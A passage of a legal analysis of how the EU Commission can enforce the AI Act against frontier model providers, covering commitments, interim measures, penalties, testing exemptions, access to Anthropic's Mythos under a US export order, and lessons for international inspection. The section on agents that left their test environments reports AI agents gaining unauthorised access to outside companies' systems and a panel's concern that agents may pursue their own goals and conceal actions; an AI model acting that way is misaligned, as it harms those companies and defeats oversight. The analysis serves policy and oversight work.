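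The Commission also depends on the provider to carry out a withdrawal. Article 93 gives the Commission no power to switch off an API or block access to one. If a provider ignores a request to withdraw its model, the Commission can fine it for that as well.

### Binding commitments

The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before it requests a measure. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compared this to competition law, where companies can end an investigation by offering to change their behaviour, without a formal finding that they broke the law.

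A provider might try to avoid giving deep access to its model by offering commitments, such as stronger filters against cyberattacks and quarterly tests by an independent evaluator. The Office might accept them to get protection quickly, but without testing the unrestricted model it may not know whether the promised safeguards are strong enough. Christoph warned that accepting vague assurances would show providers that the Office was unwilling to confront them.

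A provider can offer commitments only on systemic risks, so it cannot use them to settle a copyright dispute. It is also unclear whether the Commission can fine a provider for breaking a binding commitment, because Article 101 covers measures that the Commission "requested", whereas the provider itself offers a commitment. The implementing regulation lets the Commission reopen a closed case when a provider breaks its commitments. For AI systems under the Office's supervision, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) expressly allows fines for broken commitments. If a model provider does not carry out the promised measures, the Commission could avoid the uncertainty by requesting them under Article 93.

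### Interim measures

The implementing regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures before it opens proceedings, such as preventing a model from being made available on the market. The Commission must make a prima facie finding that the evidence points to an infringement, and the case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. A refusal could count as the infringement, but it would not justify an interim measure without evidence of such a risk.

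CCIA Europe argued that the Commission had no right to create a power to block general-purpose AI models, because the AI Act and the EU's market surveillance rules grant that power only for AI systems. It added that blocking a model could affect many products built on it, and could be technically unworkable for open-source models. The Commission kept the power in the final text.

The wording of the AI Act supports the association. Articles 92 and 101 let the Commission set detailed rules for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to a fine, but neither mentions interim measures. The Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act both expressly grant the power to order them, so lawmakers knew how to include it.

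The Commission's best defence is that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model without first opening proceedings. On this view, the regulation only describes how the Commission may use that power in an emergency. The Commission can also cite *Camera Care* (1980), in which a British camera shop wanted a manufacturer to be made to resume deliveries while the Commission investigated. The Court of Justice held that the Commission could order interim measures in competition cases, although the law did not mention them, because it might otherwise be unable to do its work effectively.

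The Commission would probably be safest basing any emergency order on Article 93 as well as on its power to order interim measures. The order might then survive if a court struck down the interim power. A fine for disobeying the order would also be easier to defend, because Article 101 does not mention interim measures.

Article 94 of the AI Act already gives model providers a right to be heard before an interim measure, though CCIA Europe also complained that they would have none. The article, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, gives providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019). An authority must state the exact grounds for a decision, tell the company how to challenge it, and normally allow at least 10 working days for comments beforehand. If the matter is too urgent for that, the authority must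 hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the decision.

A provider could argue that it also has the right to comment before the Commission adopts an access decision. It could then propose a safer form of access, although the Commission would still make the final decision.

Uuk supported interim measures because harm from a faulty model can spread quickly through the products built on it. He asked the Commission to state that the measures also apply to models already on the market and to allow them after proceedings have opened, but the final text does neither. A court would probably accept that the Commission can stop further supply of a model already on the market. After proceedings have opened, the Commission would have to rely on Article 93 instead.

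### The missing rules on periodic penalties

A periodic penalty grows for as long as a company fails to comply, so it puts more pressure on a company that keeps refusing than a single fine does. Article 101 and the implementing regulation both mention periodic penalties for model providers, but neither sets out when the Commission may impose them or how much it may charge.

The Commission almost certainly cannot use them without those rules. In *Könecke* (1984), a dispute over a subsidy for storing beef, the Court of Justice held that even a non-criminal penalty needs a clear and unambiguous legal basis. Uuk asked the Commission to add the missing rules to the implementing regulation, and pointed out that the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act have express rules. But a penalty created by the implementing regulation would face the same objection as interim measures, and the Act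 offers less support for it. Lawmakers would probably have to amend Article 101.

The Digital Omnibus lets the Office impose periodic penalties on a company that, for example, refuses to obey a formal decision demanding information about an AI system or to submit to an inspection. The maximum appears to be 5% of the company's average daily turnover for each day. A company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion averages €100 million a day, so it could pay up to €5 million a day. If the company instead withheld documents about the model behind its chatbot, the Commission could impose a large fine but no daily penalty.

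The Commission can partly make up for this, since a longer refusal justifies a higher fine. It could also make a new demand after the first fine and fine the provider again if it refused. However, each round would require new preliminary findings and at least 21 days for the provider to reply, and the provider could argue that the Commission was punishing it twice for the same conduct.

### Time limits and collecting the money

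The five-year period for imposing a fine starts when the conduct takes place or, if it continues, when it ends. A provider that keeps withholding a document is arguably still refusing, so the period would not start until it complied.

A misleading answer is more likely to count as a single act. If a provider sends one on 1 October 2026, the Commission has until 1 October 2031 to impose a fine. If the Commission sends another information request about the matter on 1 March 2029, a new five-year period runs until 1 March 2034. Further steps in the investigation can extend the deadline, but not beyond 1 October 2036 unless a court case suspends the period. CCIA Europe wanted these steps to pause the period instead of restarting it, but the final regulation did not adopt this. The time limits apply only to fines, so they do not prevent the Commission from requesting measures under Article 93.

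Once a fine is final, the Commission has five years to collect it. Steps to enforce payment restart this period, and it pauses while the provider is allowed to pay later or a court has suspended enforcement.

Under the EU Treaty, national authorities help enforce the Commission's fines. This works if the provider has bank accounts, offices or customers' payments in the EU. Collecting from an American developer with few European assets could be harder, because American courts generally do not enforce foreign penalties. Losing access to European customers may then be a greater threat than the fine.

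### Challenging a decision in court

A provider can ask the General Court to annul an access decision under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It has two months from notification to do so, plus ten days under the Court's rules. The provider could argue that the Commission gave inadequate reasons, denied it a hearing or demanded more than the Commission needed. It could also argue that the implementing regulation unlawfully extends Article 92, for example by including hosting infrastructure.

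To obtain a suspension in the meantime, the provider must show that it has an arguable case and would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm. The court's president then weighs that harm against the public interest in the evaluation.

Proving irreparable harm may be difficult if only officials will see the secret. In 2004, at an earlier stage of the *Akzo Nobel* dispute, the President of the Court of Justice held that the Commission's reading of possibly privileged documents was not enough to show such harm. If the company won, the Commission would have to remove the documents from its file and could not use them as evidence. A provider would have a stronger argument against handing over a copy of its weights, because someone could steal the copy from the Commission before the court ruled. That argument would be much weaker if evaluators worked on the provider's own servers.

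A provider that refuses access risks a fine unless the access decision has been suspended. If the General Court later annuls the decision, any fine for disobeying it should also become invalid. But a provider that misses the deadline for challenging the access decision probably cannot contest that decision's validity when it appeals against the fine.

The EU courts have broader powers over fines than over access decisions. They can annul an unlawful access decision but cannot replace it with their own. Under Article 101, they can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, so a provider that appeals risks a larger one.

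## Unreleased models and models that another government restricts

The AI Act's rules for models apply once a provider places a model on the EU market, and a decision requiring access is useful only if the provider is free to comply. Several of the models that most worried European officials in 2026 did not meet these conditions. Some were still in testing, and another, Anthropic's Mythos, was available only to selected organisations. For part of June, the United States government barred all foreigners from using Mythos.

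### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that a model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. In September Google said that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems, as Soares reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026).

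The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, studied the OpenAI incident. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel wrote that the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. It was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. If the panel is right, part of the danger arises during development, before a provider has sold anything in Europe.

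The Commission's enforcement powers took effect days after OpenAI's disclosure. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized technology firms, complained that Europe had been silent about the incident (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). The Commission's press release on the new powers listed AI acting outside human control among the risks that the rules address (copied in 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). On 9 October Virkkunen said the existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

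### The October requests

On 14 October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had already given the AI Office some documents voluntarily. The Office considered these insufficient and sent formal information requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report.

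Virkkunen spoke about information requests in Dublin the same day but did not name the companies. She listed security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models' use. The August requests covered the same subjects, so her speech did not confirm that the Office had sent new ones. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that Virkkunen had told the scientific panel about the first requests five days earlier. In those requests, the Office had asked whether developers run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of. The European Commission confirmed the separate requests to OpenAI and Anthropic on 25 November.

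Unlike documents that a company volunteers, replies to the Office's formal requests clearly count as information gathered under Article 91. If the Office finds that information insufficient, it can demand access to any model that the Act covers.

In early December a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing both companies' replies. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg's sources said the Commission had asked whether the breaches affected organisations based in the EU. The sources expected formal proceedings in December or possibly January. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

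### What the Act exempts

The Commission may have trouble turning these replies into a case, because several provisions of the AI Act exempt research and testing:

- Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity regarding AI systems or AI models" that takes place "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service".
- Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a developer has "specifically developed and put into service" for one purpose only, "scientific research and development".
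- Article 3(63), which defines general-purpose AI models, leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market".

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. The Act's definitions support him. Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, and a company whose agent escapes has not supplied it to anyone.

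A Commission official, speaking anonymously, gave Euronews the opposite view. "We won't enforce in the testing phase," the official said, adding that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

In *Intel* (2017), a competition case, the Court of Justice accepted that the Commission can act against conduct abroad if its effects in the EU are foreseeable, immediate and substantial. But the AI Act has its own rules on scope, and for models they depend on where the provider places the model on the market. Article 2(1)(c) extends the Act to foreign companies when the output of their AI system is "used in the Union", but that rule concerns systems, and it would be odd to describe the victim of an attack as using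 the attacker's output.

The Commission could also point out that Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that has reached another company's servers is operating in the real world. However, the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of an AI system outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data about it. An accidental escape fits this definition poorly, though a test that a developer deliberately ran with open internet access would fit it better.

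In *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) reads the exemption for scientific research as covering only models that a developer builds and uses solely for that research. On this reading, a model that the developer also intends to sell would not qualify. A "model organism", which researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the behaviour, might qualify.

Pistillo uses the EU's chemicals law to distinguish scientific research from product-oriented research. The law's criteria are the purpose of the research and whether it takes place at laboratory scale under controlled conditions. He warns that the comparison is imperfect because some pure science, such as the work at CERN's particle collider, is done on a very large scale. Still, if an AI agent escaped from a test, the company would struggle to argue that it had controlled the test conditions.

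### The duty to manage risk over a model's whole life

The Commission has a stronger argument if it starts from models that a company has released. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from their "development", as well as their sale and use. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, calls for measures "along the entire model lifecycle", including before release. Signatories have promised to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable.

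Pistillo distinguishes this duty from the question of whether the Act covers models that never leave the company. Once the Act covers a model, the provider may have to answer for how it managed risks before the model's release.

Suppose an agent escapes during a test in June and the company releases the underlying model in the EU in September. Article 2(8) exempts the June test because the model was unreleased. From September, the company is the provider of a model on the EU market, so the Office can ask whether its risk assessment took the escape into account and what it changed before release. If the company changed nothing, the Commission could argue that the assessment was inadequate when the model was released, without having to prove that the escape itself broke the law. But if the company abandons the model after the June test, the duty to assess risks would not apply, because the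 model never reached the market.

Bloomberg's sources seem to go further, saying that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A provider could reply that this would leave almost nothing of the exemption for testing, at least for the most capable models. The Code cannot settle the dispute, because a voluntary code cannot extend the law. A court would probably look for a reading that gives both provisions some effect, such as holding providers responsible at release for what they learned in testing.

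The exemption in Article 2(8) also stops applying to a model once it is on the market, even if the company keeps testing it. In September Anthropic reported that four of its models, including Mythos 5, had reached the open internet during misconfigured evaluations, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. To decide whether the exemption covered each test, the Commission would have to compare the test's date with the date Anthropic first offered that model in the EU.

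Article 101, which allows fines, has applied only since 2 August 2026. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids penalties heavier than those in force at the time of the offence. The Commission would therefore have a weak case for fining OpenAI over something that happened in July. It would have a stronger case if the failure continued into August, for example if the company had still not updated a risk assessment.

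### Models that only the developer uses

A developer can also use a finished model in its own business without selling it. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that such models are outside the Act. Pistillo considers the question open but sets out how the Act could apply to them.

His argument begins with a company that builds a model into an internal tool, such as an agent that writes code. Under Article 3(11), a provider puts an AI system into service when it supplies the system for its "own use in the Union". Giving the tool to engineers in a Dublin or Paris office could meet that definition. Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, treats a model as placed on the market once its provider has built it into its own system and put that system into service. On this reading, the company becomes the provider of a general-purpose model even if the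 model has no customers.

The argument is limited by the same recital, under which the duties for models do not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A tool that summarises meetings would probably be exempt, but an agent that writes much of the code behind a paid service might not be. A company could also partly avoid the argument by not giving its European staff access to the tool. Pistillo himself acknowledges that a very broad reading of "placing on the market" would erase most of the difference between that phrase and "putting into service", which lawmakers evidently meant to be separate.

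The answer affects the most capable models, because developers often use these internally before anyone else can. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it publicly. Pistillo also cites a METR report that put companies' internal models about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026, which is a long time if a model is used to help design its successor.

The AI Office can ask about an unreleased model when the answer bears on a model that the AI Act covers. It probably cannot demand access to the unreleased model, because Article 92 provides only for evaluations of general-purpose AI models, and the definition excludes models still in development. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. The EU could avoid this uncertainty by adding a similar requirement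 to the AI Act.

### Mythos, April to September 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and said that it could outperform people at finding and exploiting security weaknesses, so the company gave access only to vetted organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing. EU institutions also wanted access, to find out how the model might affect European networks.

Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, told a committee of the European Parliament on 6 May that talks with Anthropic had not produced access to its Mythos model. Anthropic had declined to take part in the session, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Sioli reminded members that the company would come under her office's jurisdiction on 2 August. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said that the Commission would then make sure it received access to Mythos if it needed it. *OpenAI grants European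 Commission access to new model* (LaCasse) reports these remarks. It also reports that George Osborne, a former British finance minister who now works for OpenAI, had written to the Commission to offer access to that company's new cyber-capable model.

In May, thirty members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Virkkunen asking that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, be given access. Late that month, Anthropic proposed giving ENISA access, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

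In early June the two sides were discussing how ENISA could use the model securely. A source told Pisonero Hernández (*Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*) that the priority was to agree on terms and a framework guaranteeing "secure access". A Commission spokesman welcomed the progress and stressed the need for a clear picture of the model's potential risks. A source at ENISA said the access was not yet confirmed.

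On 12 June the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for every foreign national, including its own employees. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), the ban applied to people "whether inside or outside the United States", and Anthropic responded by switching off both models for all customers. It presumably had no quick way to check each user's nationality.

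The Commerce Department withdrew the restrictions on 30 June. According to Sobhan (2026), *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Fable 5 then became available worldwide again, but Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations.

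In September Regnier confirmed that ENISA had received access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get. The British institute, AISI, did not get it either, according to an insider quoted by Techzine. ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it had gained access to within about a week of the model's release on 3 September.

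### Access by agreement

Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily gave ENISA access for its tests. ENISA is a separate agency that advises on cybersecurity and does not enforce the AI Act. The power to demand access belongs to the Commission under Article 92. The Next Web misread the Act when it described ENISA's tests as one of the first clear examples of the system that the Act was designed to create, and attributed regulators' access to Article 55, which sets out duties for providers.

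ENISA may use Mythos only for defensive purposes. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which configuration ENISA received, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model's safeguards are switched on. In an access decision, the Commission would set these conditions itself and could fine a provider that did not meet them. The secrecy rules may also differ. Article 339 of the Treaty binds ENISA's staff, but Article 78 of the AI Act covers people involved in applying the Act, which may not include a cybersecurity agency testing a model for its own purposes.

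A voluntary arrangement had advantages for the EU, though. OpenAI's offer gave ENISA a new model within days, whereas the Commission would first have had to consult the AI Board, write a reasoned decision and set a deadline. ENISA could also use the model for work that Article 92 does not allow. An evaluation under that article must assess compliance or investigate systemic risk, and it would be hard to justify searching Europe's own software for flaws on either ground. Finding those flaws so that they could be repaired was much of the reason for wanting Mythos.

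The American order was in force for only 18 days of the roughly five-month wait, so it cannot account for most of the delay. Negotiations over the nature and scope of access took much of the rest. Part of the problem was on the European side, since a developer has good reason to ask where a foreign agency will run a model skilled at hacking. The Commission and ENISA are now preparing a European plan for access to advanced models. It includes a secure testing platform, which they are building with the Commission's Joint Research Centre and expect to finish by the end of 2026. The Commission has not said whether the powers it was due to gain in August influenced Anthropic.

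It is also uncertain whether Regnier's promise in May was legally sound. The Act does not cover every model Anthropic owns just because the company sells other models in Europe. A release to selected customers can count as placing a model on the market, even if they pay nothing. So if Anthropic supplied the April version to a single company in the EU, the Act probably covered it. If Anthropic supplied it only to organisations outside the EU, the Commission had no clear basis for demanding access.

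The Commission's position had improved by August. According to Techzine, Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5 with more restrictions, and Fable 5 was on sale in Europe. The Commission could argue that the model was therefore on the EU market, and that Mythos was the version with fewer safeguards, which the evaluators needed to see. Anthropic might answer that it had never offered that version in Europe. The Commission would probably have the stronger argument, because the law regulates the model, whatever name a company sells it under.

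### An access decision against an American order

The Commission could not have adopted an access decision while the order stood in June, because its powers began only in August. It could have asked Anthropic for access voluntarily, but Anthropic could not have agreed without breaking American law. Lutnick kept the option of restoring the restrictions. If he does, an access decision could conflict with American law, now that the Commission has the power to adopt one.

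If the Commerce Department reissued the same order and the Commission then adopted an access decision for Fable 5, the AI Office's own staff would almost certainly be barred from using the model. The ban depends on the user's nationality, and the Office's job advertisements are open only to EU citizens. Testing the model on Anthropic's servers in California would therefore not help. Anthropic's European employees could not set up the access either.

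The Commission might get around the ban by appointing American experts. It lists two members of its scientific panel under the United States, Miles Brundage and Michael Chen. In principle, they could test the model in America and send their conclusions to Brussels. But American export rules might limit what they could report, because sharing technical information with foreigners can count as an export. The experts might be allowed to report that the model can break into a certain kind of network, but not to share the full record of how it did so. They would also be taking a personal legal risk by doing this work for a European regulator.

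An information request would be more likely to succeed. The June order concerned access to the models, so Anthropic might still have been able to hand over existing risk assessments and test results. The Commission could learn from these documents whether Anthropic had found a danger that also affected Europe, but it could not use them to check the company's claims.

If Anthropic refused access because of the order, the Commission would have to decide whether to fine it. The refusal would be intentional in the ordinary sense, but Anthropic would argue that it had no choice. In *Ladbroke Racing* (1997), a dispute over betting on French horse races, the Court of Justice held that companies do not infringe competition law if national legislation leaves them no room to act differently. That case concerned a member state's legislation, and EU judges might be reluctant to extend the principle to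 a US government order, because any foreign government could then exempt its companies from European law by issuing an order.

They would probably also consider the company's position. In *Bank Melli Iran* (2021), a German telecoms company had ended its contracts with an Iranian bank that was under American sanctions. The EU's "blocking statute" forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions, but the Court of Justice told the German court to consider how much the telecoms company stood to lose in the United States before undoing the termination. The statute covers listed American laws on Cuba and Iran, so it would not currently apply to an export order on AI. The Commission could add AI export laws to the list, but the statute mainly binds companies and residents of the EU, and Anthropic's parent company is American.

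The Commission's usual threats would also be much less effective. A provider normally wants to cooperate to keep its European customers, but in June Anthropic had already lost them, at least for these two models, because of the American order. A large fine would still hurt, but violating export controls can bring criminal penalties at home. A fine could also lead the American government to intervene. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under the Digital Markets Act, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price", as Soares reported in July.

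Some European lawmakers called the US government's ability to shut off access to American models a "kill switch" and said that the EU needed to secure its own AI supply. The Commission could more easily evaluate models from a European developer such as Mistral, but the Office would learn nothing from this about an American model that attackers might use against Europe.

Governments can also restrict a model without issuing an order. In June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the US government's request, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that he did not think the process was optimal. A provider that cited such a request to justify not complying with an access decision would have a much weaker defence than Anthropic's, because American law would not have prevented it from complying.

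## How far this is a precedent for international inspection

An international agreement on frontier AI would need a way to check that developers comply, and much of the evidence would be inside models that companies keep secret. The AI Act is arguably the nearest existing precedent, because it lets an authority outside a developer's home country compel access to a closed model. But the Commission has barely used these powers. AISI, the British institute, has far more practice in testing closed models, and the Chemical Weapons Convention has older and better-tested rules for protecting the companies its inspectors visit.

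### Testing by consent in Britain and the United States

AISI often tests models before their release, sometimes with the safeguards disabled. The AI Office probably cannot demand access that early. But developers give AISI access voluntarily and can withdraw it. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the White House wanted American officials to review new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before AISI did, "because they're American companies". Anthropic had by then declined, for the second time within a month, to submit a model to AISI, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The administration dropped its request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

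AISI has no legal right to access models, so a company would not have to weigh such a right against a request from Washington. The White House therefore did not need an order like the June export ban. The Commission would be in a stronger position if the model were already on sale in Europe.

The American government also relies on consent for its own tests. Trump's June AI order gives the government no authority to approve or block a release (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026), but it did not publish the framework (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

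PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that officials at CAISSI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI safety, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. That makes American test results less useful as evidence to other governments, which cannot see what the tests cover or be sure that the testers are independent.

### Compulsory checks in Illinois and China

Illinois will be the first American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California's legislature passed an audit requirement in 2024, but the governor vetoed the bill. An audit law can make outside scrutiny compulsory without giving the state access to the model. The state then doesn't have to store the developer's secrets, but it depends on a private auditor whom the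 developer normally pays.

Since August 2023, China's interim measures on generative AI have required a company to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm if it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion. Regulators can require the company to explain its training data and algorithms, and must keep its trade secrets confidential. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials were asking models from companies including Alibaba and ByteDance long lists of questions, many of them on politically sensitive subjects.

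The table compares these arrangements with the AI Act. The entries on secrecy for AISI and on access and secrecy for Illinois are inferences from how voluntary testing and private audits usually work.

| | Compulsory? | Depth of access | Protection of secrets | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Yes, once a model is on the EU market | Up to weights, source code and servers | Legal duty of secrecy, enforceable in court | Fines of up to 3% of turnover, or €15 million if higher; withdrawal of the model |
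| AISI | No | Whatever the developer agrees to, often before release | Mainly agreements with developers | None |
| US federal tests | No | Whatever the developer agrees to | Unclear, as the framework is unpublished | None for declining |
| Illinois audits | Yes, from 2028 | Private auditors see the evidence | Mainly the audit contract | Enforcement by the state |
| Chinese assessment | Yes, before public launch | Answers to test questions; explanations of data and algorithms | Officials' legal duty of secrecy | No public launch; suspension of the service |

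China also forces developers to submit to government tests, and its assessment is compulsory at an earlier stage than the EU's. The AI Act stands out because it expressly gives the AI Office access to weights and servers, and because most of the frontier developers it covers are foreign. A Chinese developer mainly has to satisfy its own government, whereas an international inspectorate would nearly always deal with companies that regard it as foreign, as the AI Office does with OpenAI and Anthropic.

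### Procedures that an inspectorate could copy

The European Commission's implementing regulation requires that access suit the purpose of the evaluation, and an international inspectorate could adopt this rule almost unchanged. The rule might work better in a treaty, because the treaty could list the permitted purposes in advance. If states agreed to limit the computation used in training, inspectors would need training records and data from the chips, but would have little reason to read the company's source code. If states agreed on minimum safeguards, inspectors would need to test the model with and without them.

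The rules on vetting experts would need more changes. The EU checks whether experts are independent of AI companies, but inspectors who work for several governments would also have to be independent of those governments. The inspected country would probably insist on the right to reject individual inspectors in advance, whereas a provider under the AI Act can only submit observations about an expert.

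An inspectorate could also copy the EU's rule that a secrecy claim can fail if the company does not justify it. That would work for commercial secrets, but a government is unlikely to explain to foreign officials why a document is classified, or to accept that they may publish it if the explanation is poor.

Confidentiality rings could help when the evidence against one developer comes from another. The accused company's government would also have to accept a redacted version of that evidence. The ring members' home countries would have to agree to prosecute leaks, because an international inspectorate would have no criminal courts of its own.

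The EU's power to require a provider to disable its logs would be much harder to copy. Few governments would let inspectors from a rival country work inside an AI company's systems without a record of what they did.

### What depends on the EU

Developers have a strong commercial reason to cooperate with the Commission, because they want to sell to the EU's roughly 450 million people. An international inspectorate would have no market of its own, but its member states could create similar pressure by agreeing to keep uninspected models out of their markets. This would not influence a government that builds models only for its own use.

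An EU regulation binds companies directly, whereas a treaty binds governments, which usually have to pass their own laws before inspectors can enter a private company. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the law implementing it until October 1998, and inspections of the American chemical industry began only in 2000. A similar delay in inspecting AI would last through several generations of models.

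The EU's courts can settle a dispute between the Commission and a provider, and their rulings bind both sides. States rarely accept that kind of authority over matters they consider vital to their security. Without such a court, companies under international inspection would have less protection against excessive demands, and inspectors would have no quick way to overcome a refusal.

The Commission can send Anthropic an access decision without the US government's permission, but the June export order showed that the US government can stop a company from complying. A treaty could be stronger than the AI Act on this point, although getting the United States to agree to one would be difficult. If the United States had agreed to inspections, it would breach the treaty by using an export ban to keep inspectors out, and the company would no longer face conflicting demands from two legal systems.

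### How chemical weapons inspectors protect company secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 member states. Its inspectors visit private companies because many ordinary factories use or make chemicals that could also be used to make weapons. The inspectors work for the OPCW, an organisation in The Hague. The chemical industry took part in trial inspections and advised the treaty's negotiators on how to protect its secrets.

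One result was "managed access", which the treaty sets out in detail for challenge inspections, the kind one state requests because it suspects another. The inspected state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit the analysis of samples to whether they contain chemicals on the treaty's lists, or have inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of seeing all of them. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that nothing it has hidden is used for a banned purpose.

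Suppose inspectors suspect a pesticide factory of making a nerve agent. The company covers the control panels, which show the temperatures and pressures it uses, and lets the inspectors take a sample. Their instrument compares the sample only with a library of relevant chemicals and finds no match. The inspectors learn that the sample contains no listed nerve agent without learning how the company makes its pesticide.

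The treaty's Confidentiality Annex governs the information inspectors do obtain. The OPCW may require only the minimum it needs, must classify it by sensitivity, and may show it only to staff who need it for their work. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. A member state receives at least 30 days' notice before an employee gets clearance to see confidential information about activities on its territory. A special commission can consider disputes over leaks.

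Companies have less recourse after a leak under these rules than under EU law. The Annex says the OPCW is not liable for breaches of confidentiality by its staff, although its head can waive their immunity so that a national court can try them. *Adams* shows that the EU may have to pay compensation when the Commission breaches its duty of secrecy.

The Convention gives the inspected side more control over how leaks are prevented than the AI Act does. The inspected state chooses many of the protective measures, while under the AI Act the Commission sets the conditions of access. BSA's proposal that developers keep custody of their models during an evaluation is closer to managed access than anything the final EU regulation guarantees.

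OPCW inspectors have carried out thousands of routine industrial inspections, but no state has ever requested a challenge inspection. Inspectors therefore have much experience of managed access where the inspected state wants to cooperate, but little where it has something to hide. American law forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis and lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. If Congress attached the same right of refusal to an AI treaty, a president could exclude the models that other countries most wanted to inspect.

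### When an inspector could copy the whole secret

A chemical inspector who steals a sample may learn something about the product but still needs a factory to make it, whereas someone who copies a model's weights has the finished product and needs only computers to run it. Managed access to AI models would therefore have to prevent copying above all. Covering equipment or switching off computers would not be enough, because inspectors can test a model only while it is running.

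The nearest equivalent of the chemical instrument is a test that runs on the developer's own servers and sends out only the result. Limiting how much data can leave the inspection room makes theft much harder. A thief could copy one terabyte of model weights in a little over two hours over a connection of one gigabit per second, but would need about 270 years if the room could send out only 10 megabytes a day. The limit would not protect training methods, so inspectors should see those only if their task requires it.

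*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a similar approach on a larger scale, in which strong security keeps weights inside a data centre that monitors watch closely. It also suggests that an AI system both sides trust could evaluate a model and report only whether the model complies with the agreement, so nobody would need to see its secrets. This second idea depends on favourable developments in AI technology, and both sides would have to be sure that the evaluating system was accurate and that neither had tampered with it.

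A negative result can also be weaker evidence in an AI test than in a chemical one. A working instrument can show that a sample contains no nerve agent above a certain concentration. A model that fails a test may still have the ability being tested, as explained in "What an evaluator can learn from each level of access", so AI inspectors may need more access to reach the same confidence. A company can also replace one model with another in seconds, which it cannot do with a chemical reactor, so inspectors would have to keep checking the digital fingerprint of the weights in use.

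### Passing secrets to authorities outside the EU

Governments in an international agreement would also have to share some of what they learn. Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act already lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators in countries outside the EU. They must first have an arrangement with that country "guaranteeing an adequate level of confidentiality". The exchange must also be necessary and comply with the relevant international and trade agreements.

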